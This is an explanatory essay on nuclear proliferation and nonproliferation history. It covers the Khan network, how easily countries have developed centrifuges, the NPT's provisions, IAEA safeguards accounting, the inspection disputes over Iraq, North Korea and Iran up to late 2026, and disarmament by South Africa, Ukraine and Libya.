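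Khan later sold designs and second-hand parts to other governments. Iran received its first drawings and components in 1987 and built its programme in secret until outsiders exposed it in 2002, which began the long dispute over inspections. Libya also bought equipment, but American and British intelligence had penetrated Khan's network by 2000. In 2003 they traced a shipment from the factory and intercepted the ship carrying it, shortly before Libya agreed to disarm. Iraq turned Khan down because it feared a trap.

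North Korea did better with what it bought. It chose the later of Pakistan's two main designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Centrifuges have since helped it enlarge its stock of bomb material. But its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's sales did not bring forward its first bomb.

### How many countries could manage alone

In his 2014 article, Kemp argues that most countries with centrifuges developed the technology themselves, and that Khan's network has distracted governments from this larger problem. He studied the history of every programme he could find. The article's abstract refers to twenty countries, and Kemp mentions 21 programmes in an MIT News *3 Questions* interview. He interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

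Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news article that quotes the paper, reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", while LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* gives the figure as 13 of 20. By either count, about two-thirds of the sample succeeded with few resources. Kemp thinks technology stopped being a serious barrier in the 1970s and 1980s.

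His chapter in Sokolski's volume describes these programmes in more detail. After the United States released Zippe's reports, new programmes started in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil, and almost all used the reports. The early American and British teams each had at most 15 technical staff, mostly without advanced degrees or relevant experience, and perfected a machine in about 15 months. Britain later hired unskilled workers, including milkmen, to assemble its centrifuges. The slowest independent programme, in Australia, took almost six years, but it never had more than six people. On average, a country needed 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a basic centrifuge that it could mass-produce.

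This average makes the task look somewhat easier than it is. It covers only the time to develop the machine, and a country must then build thousands of machines and run them together before it has any bomb material. It also leaves out programmes that never produced a working centrifuge. Britain had help from the United States, which deliberately gave it the technology in 1960, and the American team could draw on Zippe's work in Virginia. Many of the other countries, such as Sweden, Italy and Japan, had strong industries, so their success is weak evidence about what Peru or Egypt could do.

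The record also cannot show that secrecy was bound to fail, because nearly all these programmes began after the key information had become public. If the Commission had classified Zippe's reports in 1958, German and Dutch engineers would still have had the idea, but Australia and Brazil might have needed longer. The 1964 estimate suggests a delay of two or three years. The secrecy that officials did impose mostly protected the advanced machines that a fuel company needs to compete on price, while basic machines are enough for a government that wants a few bombs.

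### Whether foreign help speeds a programme

Political scientists disagree about what Khan's customers gained. Matthew Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that sensitive nuclear transfers make it easier for countries to get nuclear weapons. Montgomery, who uses Kroenig's count of these transfers, thinks that Khan's network slowed proliferation. He cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries working alone on simpler machines averaged two.

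It is hard to say how much of that four-year difference came from Khan's drawings. Pakistan had less industry than most of the countries behind the average, and would probably have been slower with any design. Its plutonium and uranium programmes also competed with each other. But Pakistan gave up a simpler machine for Khan's, so the drawings probably delayed it somewhat. The historian Feroz Khan writes that the network gave Iran a head start, whereas Kemp thinks Iran would have done better with the simpler Soviet type.

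Kemp finds two countries that clearly gained time from foreign help, South Africa and Iraq. In both cases the help came from experienced German engineers. Iraq's centrifuge programme started in 1987 and floundered until the engineers helped it build a modified Urenco machine, which it tested just before war broke out in January 1991. Zippe's career also shows how much an experienced person can pass on, whereas Khan's customers mostly got incomplete drawings and second-hand parts.

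A separate dispute concerns ordinary civilian help, such as reactors and training. Matthew Fuhrmann, another contributor to Sokolski's volume, argues that the spread of civilian nuclear technology makes weapons more likely. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that a power programme gives a country useful skills, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to notice and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Fuhrmann's argument seems stronger on a country's ability, and Miller's on how its government decides to use that ability.

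### Bad management and the value of delay

Some countries fail even with enough money and information. Jacques Hymans and other political scientists, whose work Montgomery draws on, blame poor government. Rulers who run the state through personal loyalty seem to seek nuclear weapons more often than other rulers but succeed less often, because they manage their scientists badly. Kemp partly agrees. He told MIT News that a state must still know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not.

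This weakens Kemp's conclusion more than he acknowledges. The countries that built centrifuges easily were mostly well run, and most of them never built a bomb. If the governments that most want a bomb are often the worst at organising research, export controls and secrecy can still hold them back, because a badly run programme is more likely to fail with each added obstacle. But this protection is unreliable, since Pakistan and North Korea both succeeded.

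Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of centrifuges through Khan's network a success for nonproliferation. Buying from the network slowed Khan's customers down. It also exposed them, because they all used the same parts and intelligence agencies knew which orders to watch for. Knowledge of the machines also helped saboteurs attack Iran's centrifuges, most famously with Stuxnet, a computer virus. The delay gave governments time to negotiate, and Libya had little to lose by giving up its programme because it was still so small.

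However, a delay is useful only if somebody knows that a programme exists. Kemp points out that outsiders have usually noticed nuclear weapons programmes early but have missed most centrifuge programmes. Inspectors learned of Iraq's centrifuge programme only after the 1991 war, although governments had suspected for about a decade that Iraq wanted the bomb. A country that makes its own parts places fewer foreign orders for anyone to trace. Montgomery's argument therefore applies best to countries that bought from Khan, and hardly applies to one that quietly builds Zippe's machine from the published reports.

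### Why countries want centrifuges

Kemp prefers to address states' motives for seeking the bomb, so his policy would vary from country to country. If a state wants the bomb out of fear, he would try to reduce the threat. If it wants status, which he considers a harder motive to deal with, he would try to make leaders expect condemnation for seeking the bomb, as they now do for chemical weapons. He thinks most countries with centrifuges have not built weapons because they value good relations with the United States and its partners, and because many regard giving up the bomb as part of being a responsible country.

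A government may also want centrifuges to make fuel for its power stations. In 1973 the United States feared that it could not meet demand for enriched uranium, and briefly stopped taking orders. McCone had hoped in 1960 that plentiful American fuel would discourage other countries from enriching their own uranium, but the halt in orders encouraged them to do so. Wood and colleagues calculate that enriching uranium at home, even at three times the market price, adds less than 10 per cent to the cost of nuclear power. Many governments would consider that a reasonable price for a secure supply. But a plant large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could instead make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of bombs a year.

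## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: promises and inspection

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, allows a country to build an enrichment plant for reactor fuel if it promises not to build a bomb and lets inspectors check. Governments began discussing a draft in Geneva in 1965. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970 with 43 members. It now has 191, according to the United Nations' account of the members' latest meeting, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

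### The bargain of 1968

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has tested a bomb since.

Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Under Article II, all the other members promise not to make or acquire them. Article III obliges these members to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. It also forbids every member to sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material involved.

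In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share technology, much as Atoms for Peace had done. Article V promised the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals, but this promise was never carried out. Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline, and no inspectors check whether the five comply. Article VII allows regions to ban nuclear weapons entirely, and Article VIII provides for a review conference every five years.

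Article X lets a member leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The departing member must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council, and explain what the events were. The treaty was originally set to run for 25 years, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

None of these articles requires anybody to keep reactor or enrichment technology secret, and Article IV encourages members to share nuclear technology for peaceful use. A promise not to build a bomb matters only if a country could otherwise build one, and by 1968 the American government believed that many could. West Germany, Japan, Italy and Sweden had the necessary industry. In Kemp's study, most of the countries that later mastered the centrifuge have never used it for weapons. But a member can legally acquire nearly everything a bomb programme needs and then give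 notice that it is leaving the treaty.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would burden their nuclear companies or steal commercial secrets. The standard safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's board approved in 1971, therefore limited routine inspections to agreed points in plants that a government had declared.

A country first gives the agency a list of all its nuclear material and the design of each plant. Inspectors check the list against what they find. The agency then divides each plant into areas, and the operator records and reports everything that enters or leaves each area. About once a year, the operator stops work and measures everything on site. Inspectors pick items at random, weigh them, measure their radiation and send some samples to a laboratory near Vienna.

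Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. If a seal on a container is intact, they do not have to measure the contents again. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and if they lose it, they may have to start again.

The annual calculation compares what the records show with what the operator can find:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments and waste) − closing stock

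Suppose a factory makes reactor fuel from plutonium. It starts the year with 60 kilograms, receives 400, ships 380 in finished fuel and discards 2 in waste. It should have 78 kilograms left, but the staff find only 75.5. The material unaccounted for is 2.5 kilograms.

This doesn't necessarily mean that anybody stole it, because plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, and no scale is perfect. At this type of factory the agency expects a typical measurement error of about half a per cent of the material handled, or 2 kilograms here, so an honest operator would show a gap of at least 2.5 kilograms about one year in ten. If inspectors raise an alarm only when the gap exceeds 3.3 kilograms, they will wrongly suspect an honest operator one year in twenty and have a 95 per cent chance of noticing if somebody takes 6.6 kilograms.

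Whether that is good enough depends on what the agency calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material a country would need to make one bomb, including what is lost in processing. The agency also sets a target for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target time for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
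| Plutonium still in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The invented factory passes because 6.6 kilograms is less than 8. If it handled ten times as much plutonium, the measurement error would also be ten times as large, and 66 kilograms, enough for eight bombs, would have to go missing before inspectors had the same chance of noticing. Inspectors therefore depend more on cameras, instruments in the pipes and frequent visits at large plants.

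Critics think the significant quantities are too large. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a skilled designer could manage with less. The detection times are a more serious problem. The agency estimates that a country with plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form could turn it into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so monthly inspections might discover this only after the country had finished. Safeguards give much better warning when a country has only low-enriched uranium or used fuel, which need more processing first.

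### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. In the 1980s, inspectors visited its declared reactors about twice a year and found that the fuel matched the records. Meanwhile, Iraq was spending heavily on secret plants to enrich uranium. Some were at the same research centre that inspectors visited, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

Besides centrifuges, Iraq used large electromagnets to separate uranium, a method from the Manhattan Project. The United States had declassified most of the technology decades earlier because other methods were cheaper, and Western analysts had not expected anyone to use it again. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began rushing to make a single bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to finish between inspections. The 1991 war interrupted that work. The Security Council then gave inspectors the right to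 go anywhere in Iraq, and within months they found the secret equipment.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that its board approved in 1997. A country that adopts it must also report its uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, trade in specialised equipment, and fuel research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, because enrichment plants shed tiny particles of uranium and a laboratory can measure the level of enrichment from a single particle.

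Ordinary safeguards are good at showing whether declared material has gone missing. The Additional Protocol helps inspectors look for material a government never declared. More than 140 countries have one in force, but adopting it is voluntary. Inspectors also still need a clue about where to look, and a small centrifuge plant may not provide one.

Inspectors were also right about Iraq, but governments ignored them. In March 2003 the IAEA's head told the Security Council that its inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own investigators later found no such programme.

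### Suppliers, sanctions and force

India never joined the NPT, so its nuclear explosion in 1974 did not violate the treaty, even though it relied on foreign supplies. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. They formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on lists of equipment and materials and on conditions for selling them. A buyer of a reactor, for instance, must accept safeguards on it. The group included France, which had not yet joined the treaty.

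In 1992, prompted by Iraq's purchases, the group added a list of dual-use items and agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear material. The group now has 48 members. It has no power over them, because each government applies the rules through its own export laws. In 2008 the group exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards, largely because the United States wanted to sell India reactors.

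Sanctions work best against governments that depend on the country threatening to impose them. In 1976 South Korea dropped plans to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened to withdraw support. The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its enrichment programme, but resumed it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan useful. Counting only imposed sanctions makes sanctions look less effective than they are, because it leaves out countries that gave in to a threat.

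The IAEA can't punish violators itself. If its board of 35 countries finds that a member has broken its safeguards agreement, the agency's statute obliges the board to report the matter to the Security Council. The Council can order sanctions that bind every country, or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, the same five countries that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, can veto either.

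Some governments have attacked nuclear plants without asking the Council. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Syria is not known to have built another. Iraq, however, switched to enriching uranium in secret, with many more people and much more money, so the 1981 attack may have made its programme more dangerous as well as slower.

### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one operation. Inspectors took samples, and their chemistry showed several operations over about three years. The agency asked to examine two sites where it suspected North Korea kept the waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

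North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty one day before the three-month notice period ended. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and inspectors monitored the frozen plants. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused the country of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day.

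North Korea argued that it had already served almost all of its notice in 1993 and did not have to give it again, as *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts. The IAEA's board rejected the claim that North Korea's obligations had lapsed and reported the country to the Security Council in February. The other treaty members never took a joint position on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the usual total of 191 members still includes North Korea. The Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested missiles and then a bomb in 2006.

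The inspectors did their job in this case by catching a false declaration from a few samples and raising the alarm 13 years before the test. The 1994 deal accounted for about eight of those years. But governments had no way to enforce compliance that they were willing to use, because a war with North Korea could have destroyed much of Seoul.

### Iran

The board found in 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear work for years, and reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes how the Council ordered Iran to stop certain activities and imposed sanctions when it refused. A deal in 2015 suspended the Council's resolutions. In exchange, Iran kept only a small stock of low-enriched uranium and applied the Additional Protocol. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran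 gradually abandoned the limits. In 2021 it stopped applying the protocol and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, this time for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

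A law suspending inspectors' access came into force in Iran on 2 July, as the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors* (2025) noted. In September the agency and Iran agreed on how to resume inspections. The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November inspectors were back at many undamaged sites. But they had not got into the bombed ones, and the Security Council's old sanctions had returned in the meantime. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Nuclear sites were also among the targets of this second war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

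The board put off reporting Iran to the Council for more than a year. In a joint statement reproduced in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany said that this patience had not improved Iran's cooperation. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran, with Russia, China and Niger against. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, so the vote is unlikely to lead to action.

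By November 2026 inspectors had very little access to Iran's nuclear sites. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) records that they had no access to any declared facility between the board's June and September meetings. They then visited the power reactor at Bushehr from 12 to 15 September, and Murphy reports that this undamaged site was the only one they inspected that quarter. They do not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

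The larger gap concerns 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which inspectors have not been able to check since the first attacks. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, cites an estimate by Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it, though Grossi added that this does not mean Iran has a bomb. His estimate matches the significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, since the stock contains about 265 kilograms. Enriching this material to weapons grade would take only about 1 per cent of the effort of starting with natural uranium, so a small hidden plant could do it.

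Iran says it can't let inspectors in while the United States threatens further attacks. Iran's ambassador called safe access "materially impossible", according to Liechtenstein's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), and a deputy foreign minister complained that the attackers had disrupted inspections and then used the disruption against Iran. The complaint has some merit, since Iran's declared plants were under safeguards when Israel and the United States bombed them. Iran also fears that information it gives inspectors could help its enemies choose targets. The agency replies that no technical obstacle prevents a visit and that safeguards obligations continue in wartime. Fear of new strikes explains better than the safety of inspectors why Iran has told the agency nothing about where the uranium is, since it could do so without sending anyone into a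 damaged tunnel.

The attacks wrecked machines that Iran would need years to replace, but they also ended the monitoring of the material those machines had already produced. Before the strikes, inspectors could have noticed within weeks if Iran had moved its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, whereas now only intelligence agencies might notice. Iran may also leave the treaty. RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency, reported on 23 November that Iran had drafted several withdrawal bills, which the head of a parliamentary committee said were awaiting a decision by the country's leadership.

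### The 2026 review conference

The dispute over Iran also dominated the treaty's eleventh review conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its plants. The conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the document to the members.

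Two earlier conferences had also failed. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed meeting on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talks on disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball support this, reporting that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Even if Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, many other members would have been unhappy with what remained of the draft.

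A failed conference changes nobody's legal obligations, and members can keep their promises without agreeing on a document. Still, three failures in a row suggest that they could not easily negotiate such a treaty today. The next review conference will be in 2031.

### Why nine and not twenty-five

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. President Kennedy had imagined 15, 20 or 25 in the 1970s. Six of the nine probably had the bomb before the treaty came into force in 1970. Four countries have built one since, though South Africa later gave its weapons up. North Korea is the only country that joined the treaty and then built a bomb.

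Kennedy's number is a poor measure of what would have happened without the treaty. He was describing a danger he hoped to prevent, and forecasts at the time were based largely on which countries had the industry to build a bomb. If most of those countries never wanted one, the treaty deserves less credit for their restraint.

Members' good record has a similar weakness as evidence for the treaty, because countries with no interest in the bomb had little reason not to join, while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out. But for some countries, joining was a serious commitment. West Germany, Italy and Japan waited until the mid-1970s to ratify, partly because they were reluctant to give up the option of nuclear weapons permanently. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for countries' reasons for joining, and still found that members were less likely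 to pursue nuclear weapons. However, they could only account for reasons they could measure, and a government's private intentions are hard to measure.

American protection is the main rival explanation for why these states did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had dangerous neighbours and strong industries, but the United States stationed troops there and promised nuclear retaliation if anyone attacked them. Protection does not explain Sweden or Switzerland, which had no such promise. For the allies, its effect is hard to separate from the treaty's, because the United States used their dependence to get them to join.

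Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, objects to the way experts tell this history. The word "proliferation" came from biology, where cells multiply unless something stops them. He argues that the metaphor makes the spread of nuclear weapons look natural, so that experts treat a country without the bomb as one that has not built it yet. Policy then aims to slow the spread, and people seldom ask why most governments decided against the bomb. He cites a count of 38 countries that have had nuclear weapons or taken some step towards them, of which 29 have none today. The 38 include three countries that only inherited Soviet weapons and four doubtful cases.

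Countries often turn back from nuclear weapons, which is a good reason to doubt that every country able to build a bomb will. But the count does not show that they would have turned back without the treaty. Some had stopped before 1968, but others stopped under pressure from governments that used the treaty to justify that pressure. Pelopidas's criticism applies more to confident claims that nonproliferation policy worked than to the treaty itself.

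If he is right that most governments would rather not have the bomb, inspection is useful mainly because it reassures them that their neighbours are not building one. On this view, inspectors' loss of access in Iran could matter well beyond Iran. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible.

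## South Africa, Ukraine and Libya: giving weapons up

Most countries that turned back from nuclear weapons did so before building any. South Africa had six finished bombs when its government decided to take them apart. Ukraine inherited a huge Soviet arsenal that it could not fire by itself, and Libya had bought parts for an enrichment plant that it never completed. Governments that had welcomed Ukraine's and Libya's disarmament later attacked them, and people now often cite both cases as reasons never to give weapons up.

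### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa mines uranium, and in the 1960s its scientists developed their own way of enriching it, using fixed tubes instead of a spinning machine. Secret research on nuclear explosives began in 1971, at first for use in mining. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), which draws on official documents and interviews, the prime minister redirected the work towards weapons in 1974. A pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978.

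All six were simple gun-type bombs. NTI, an American research group, estimates that each contained 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and had roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The first was ready in November 1979 and the second in December 1982. Engineers finished four more between 1987 and 1989 and had made the uranium core for a seventh. The programme cost about $200 million over ten years, according to Stumpf (1995), the nuclear official who chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs. He concluded that any reasonably advanced industrial country with modest aims could develop the technology.

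The government did not plan to use the bombs in battle. Under a strategy approved in 1978, it would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had them. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory, it would privately tell the United States about the bombs. If that brought no help, it would announce them publicly or test one underground. The government never went beyond the first step.

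### Dismantling before the announcement

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and almost immediately asked for a plan to scrap the bombs and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | The government decides to stop making nuclear weapons |
| 1 February 1990 | The pilot enrichment plant closes |
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk orders the dismantling in writing |
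| July 1990 | Engineers start taking the first bomb apart |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the treaty |
| 6 September 1991 | The last of the weapons uranium returns to the Atomic Energy Corporation |
| 16 September 1991 | A safeguards agreement comes into force |
| 30 October 1991 | South Africa declares its nuclear material |
| 17 to 23 March 1993 | Officials destroy most of the programme's remaining secret documents |
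| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the bombs |

South Africa was therefore a member of the treaty for 20 months before it admitted that it had ever built a bomb. This didn't break any rules, because the treaty covers only what a country does after it joins. The declaration of October 1991 did list a large stock of highly enriched uranium, and outsiders guessed correctly where it had come from.

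Nobody paid South Africa to disarm or gave it a written promise in return. Its leaders expected that, once it had also ended apartheid, other countries would resume nuclear trade with it and African countries in particular would accept it again. That largely happened. South Africa joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Africa is named after Pelindaba, where South African scientists had built their country's first bomb.

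### How inspectors checked the uranium

South Africa could have hidden a bomb's worth of uranium before it declared the rest. To rule this out, inspectors had to reconstruct what the pilot plant had produced since the 1970s. They started from the fact that enrichment moves uranium-235 around without creating or destroying it:

uranium-235 in the natural uranium fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

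The waste is hard to measure. It filled more than 270 cylinders and held far more uranium-235 in total than the highly enriched product. Operators had considered it nearly worthless, so they never mixed the contents evenly or analysed them precisely. If the waste from a plant like this held 1,400 kilograms of uranium-235, a 5 per cent measurement error would be 70 kilograms, more than South Africa put into one bomb.

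The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) estimates that about 215 kilograms of the country's enriched uranium went to a research reactor programme. Operators blended almost 170 kilograms more into fuel for power stations, because by the late 1980s they had more than they needed for weapons.

In September 1992 the inspectors reported "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 balance. They then went through thousands of operating records, including those for periods when the plant had shut down, and studied chemical losses specific to the South African process. This explained much of the gap. They also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made while it ran, and the result was consistent with the declared amount. Separately, they audited the transfers of uranium to and from the bomb factory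 and compared serial numbers on surviving parts with the logbook of each weapon.

The work took 21 months. In September 1993 the agency said only that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the figures were consistent. The plant was old and its waste records were poor, so a stronger statement would have been hard to justify. The inspectors based their conclusion on several independent checks that agreed, and on South Africa letting them visit every site they asked to see.

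Examining South Africa's bomb designs risked spreading weapon knowledge, because the International Atomic Energy Agency employs people from many countries that have promised not to acquire it. The agency had one employee with the right clearance, the American weapon engineer Robert Kelley. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, Kelley (2020) recalls that he handled every interview that touched on design, with some help from a Russian contractor. He also reports that some colleagues from countries without nuclear weapons tried hard to get design information out of the visits.

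### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers were in Ukraine, according to *The Budapest Memorandum* (Cruise, 2026). This was the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, but Moscow kept the codes needed to launch the weapons.

Ukraine had declared in 1990 that it intended to become free of nuclear weapons, but it wanted something in return. In January 1994 it agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia and receive fuel for its nuclear power stations as compensation for the uranium in the warheads. The United States also helped pay for the dismantling. On 5 December 1994 Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the leaders of Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum. The last warheads left in 1996.

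In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994), Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it and not to put economic pressure on it. They also agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments. Nearly all of the commitments repeated obligations the three governments already had to Ukraine under international law, and the memorandum set no penalty for breaking them.

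The United States deliberately kept its commitment to Ukraine vague. Averre (2026) interviewed Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who helped to negotiate the text, for *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*. The English version offered "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian versions used the word for "guarantees". Pifer had instructions to get both delegations to state on record that they understood the word in its weaker, English sense. When the Ukrainians asked what Washington would do if Russia broke its promise, the Americans replied, "we're not sending the 82nd Airborne". They said they would do something, but never discussed what.

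Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and its foreign minister declined to attend the consultation that Ukraine called. Since Russia invaded the rest of the country in 2022, Britain and the United States have sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money, though the memorandum did not oblige them to. On the memorandum's anniversary in December 2026, Bill Clinton wrote that Ukraine had done its part and had every right to expect the other signatories to do theirs (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine kept its word*, 2026).

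### Libya's unfinished programme

Libya had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, so its secret purchases from the Khan network violated its treaty obligations. In December 2003, two months after a shipload of centrifuge parts was intercepted, it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It then handed over a set of drawings and instructions for building a bomb, which Western intelligence agencies had not known about.

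Kelley was also one of the two weapon specialists who inspected Libya. Kelley (2023) reports in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the two spent about 30 working days there between them and visited around 20 sites. The Libyans said they had never used the drawings, and the inspectors found this largely true. Libya had thousands of centrifuge components but nothing close to a weapon.

The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, and Western oil companies returned. But in 2011 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, sent troops against an uprising, and the United States, Britain, France and other countries bombed his forces under a Security Council resolution to protect civilians. Rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had said in March that the disarmament deal was a trick to leave Libya defenceless.

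### Why so few capable states have the bomb

In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it was able to. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud uses this remark to show how forecasters confused ability with intention. A secret study that Defence Secretary Robert McNamara gave President Kennedy in 1963 named eight countries that might have the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Four eventually built one. The others did not, although they were at least as capable as India or South Africa.

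Robichaud attributes the small number of nuclear-armed states to protection by allies, controls on trade and material, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm that respectable countries do without the bomb. He thinks the norm may matter most. It is also the hardest to measure, because a government that fears sanctions has good reason to claim it is acting on principle.

The political scientist Scott Sagan gave the best-known account of why states build or give up nuclear weapons in 1996. Most scholars at the time assumed that a state builds the bomb when it faces a serious threat and gives it up when the threat goes away. Sagan thought this explanation was too easy to support, because a historian can nearly always find some threat just before a decision to build. He added that the bomb can serve groups inside the country, such as scientists who want a budget or politicians who want votes,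 and that leaders may build or refuse it because of what they think a modern, respected country does.

Critics have challenged this account in two ways. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro defend the importance of security, but argue that a threatened country builds a bomb only if it has no reliable protector and is strong enough that its enemies can't stop it first. Jacques Hymans focuses on individual leaders and argues that very few have the mix of fear and national pride needed to want the bomb badly, which would explain why most capable countries never try to build one. Another problem is that at least one of Sagan's three explanations will fit almost any decision after the fact, so they are more useful for questioning a single explanation than for predicting what a country will do.

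### Which explanations fit the three cases

According to Stumpf, South Africa gave up its bombs because the threat disappeared. A ceasefire took effect in Angola, where South African troops had been fighting a government backed by as many as 50,000 Cuban soldiers, and the Cold War was ending. The timing fits, but two facts suggest that the bombs had never been vital to the country's defence. In September 1985, when Stumpf himself saw little improvement in the situation, the government limited the programme to seven bombs. And according to Kelley, a safety defect discovered in about 1982 left the army without a usable weapon until 1988. The inspectors' official account attributes the delay to strict safety testing. In either case, a government that expected to need the bomb soon would probably have hurried.

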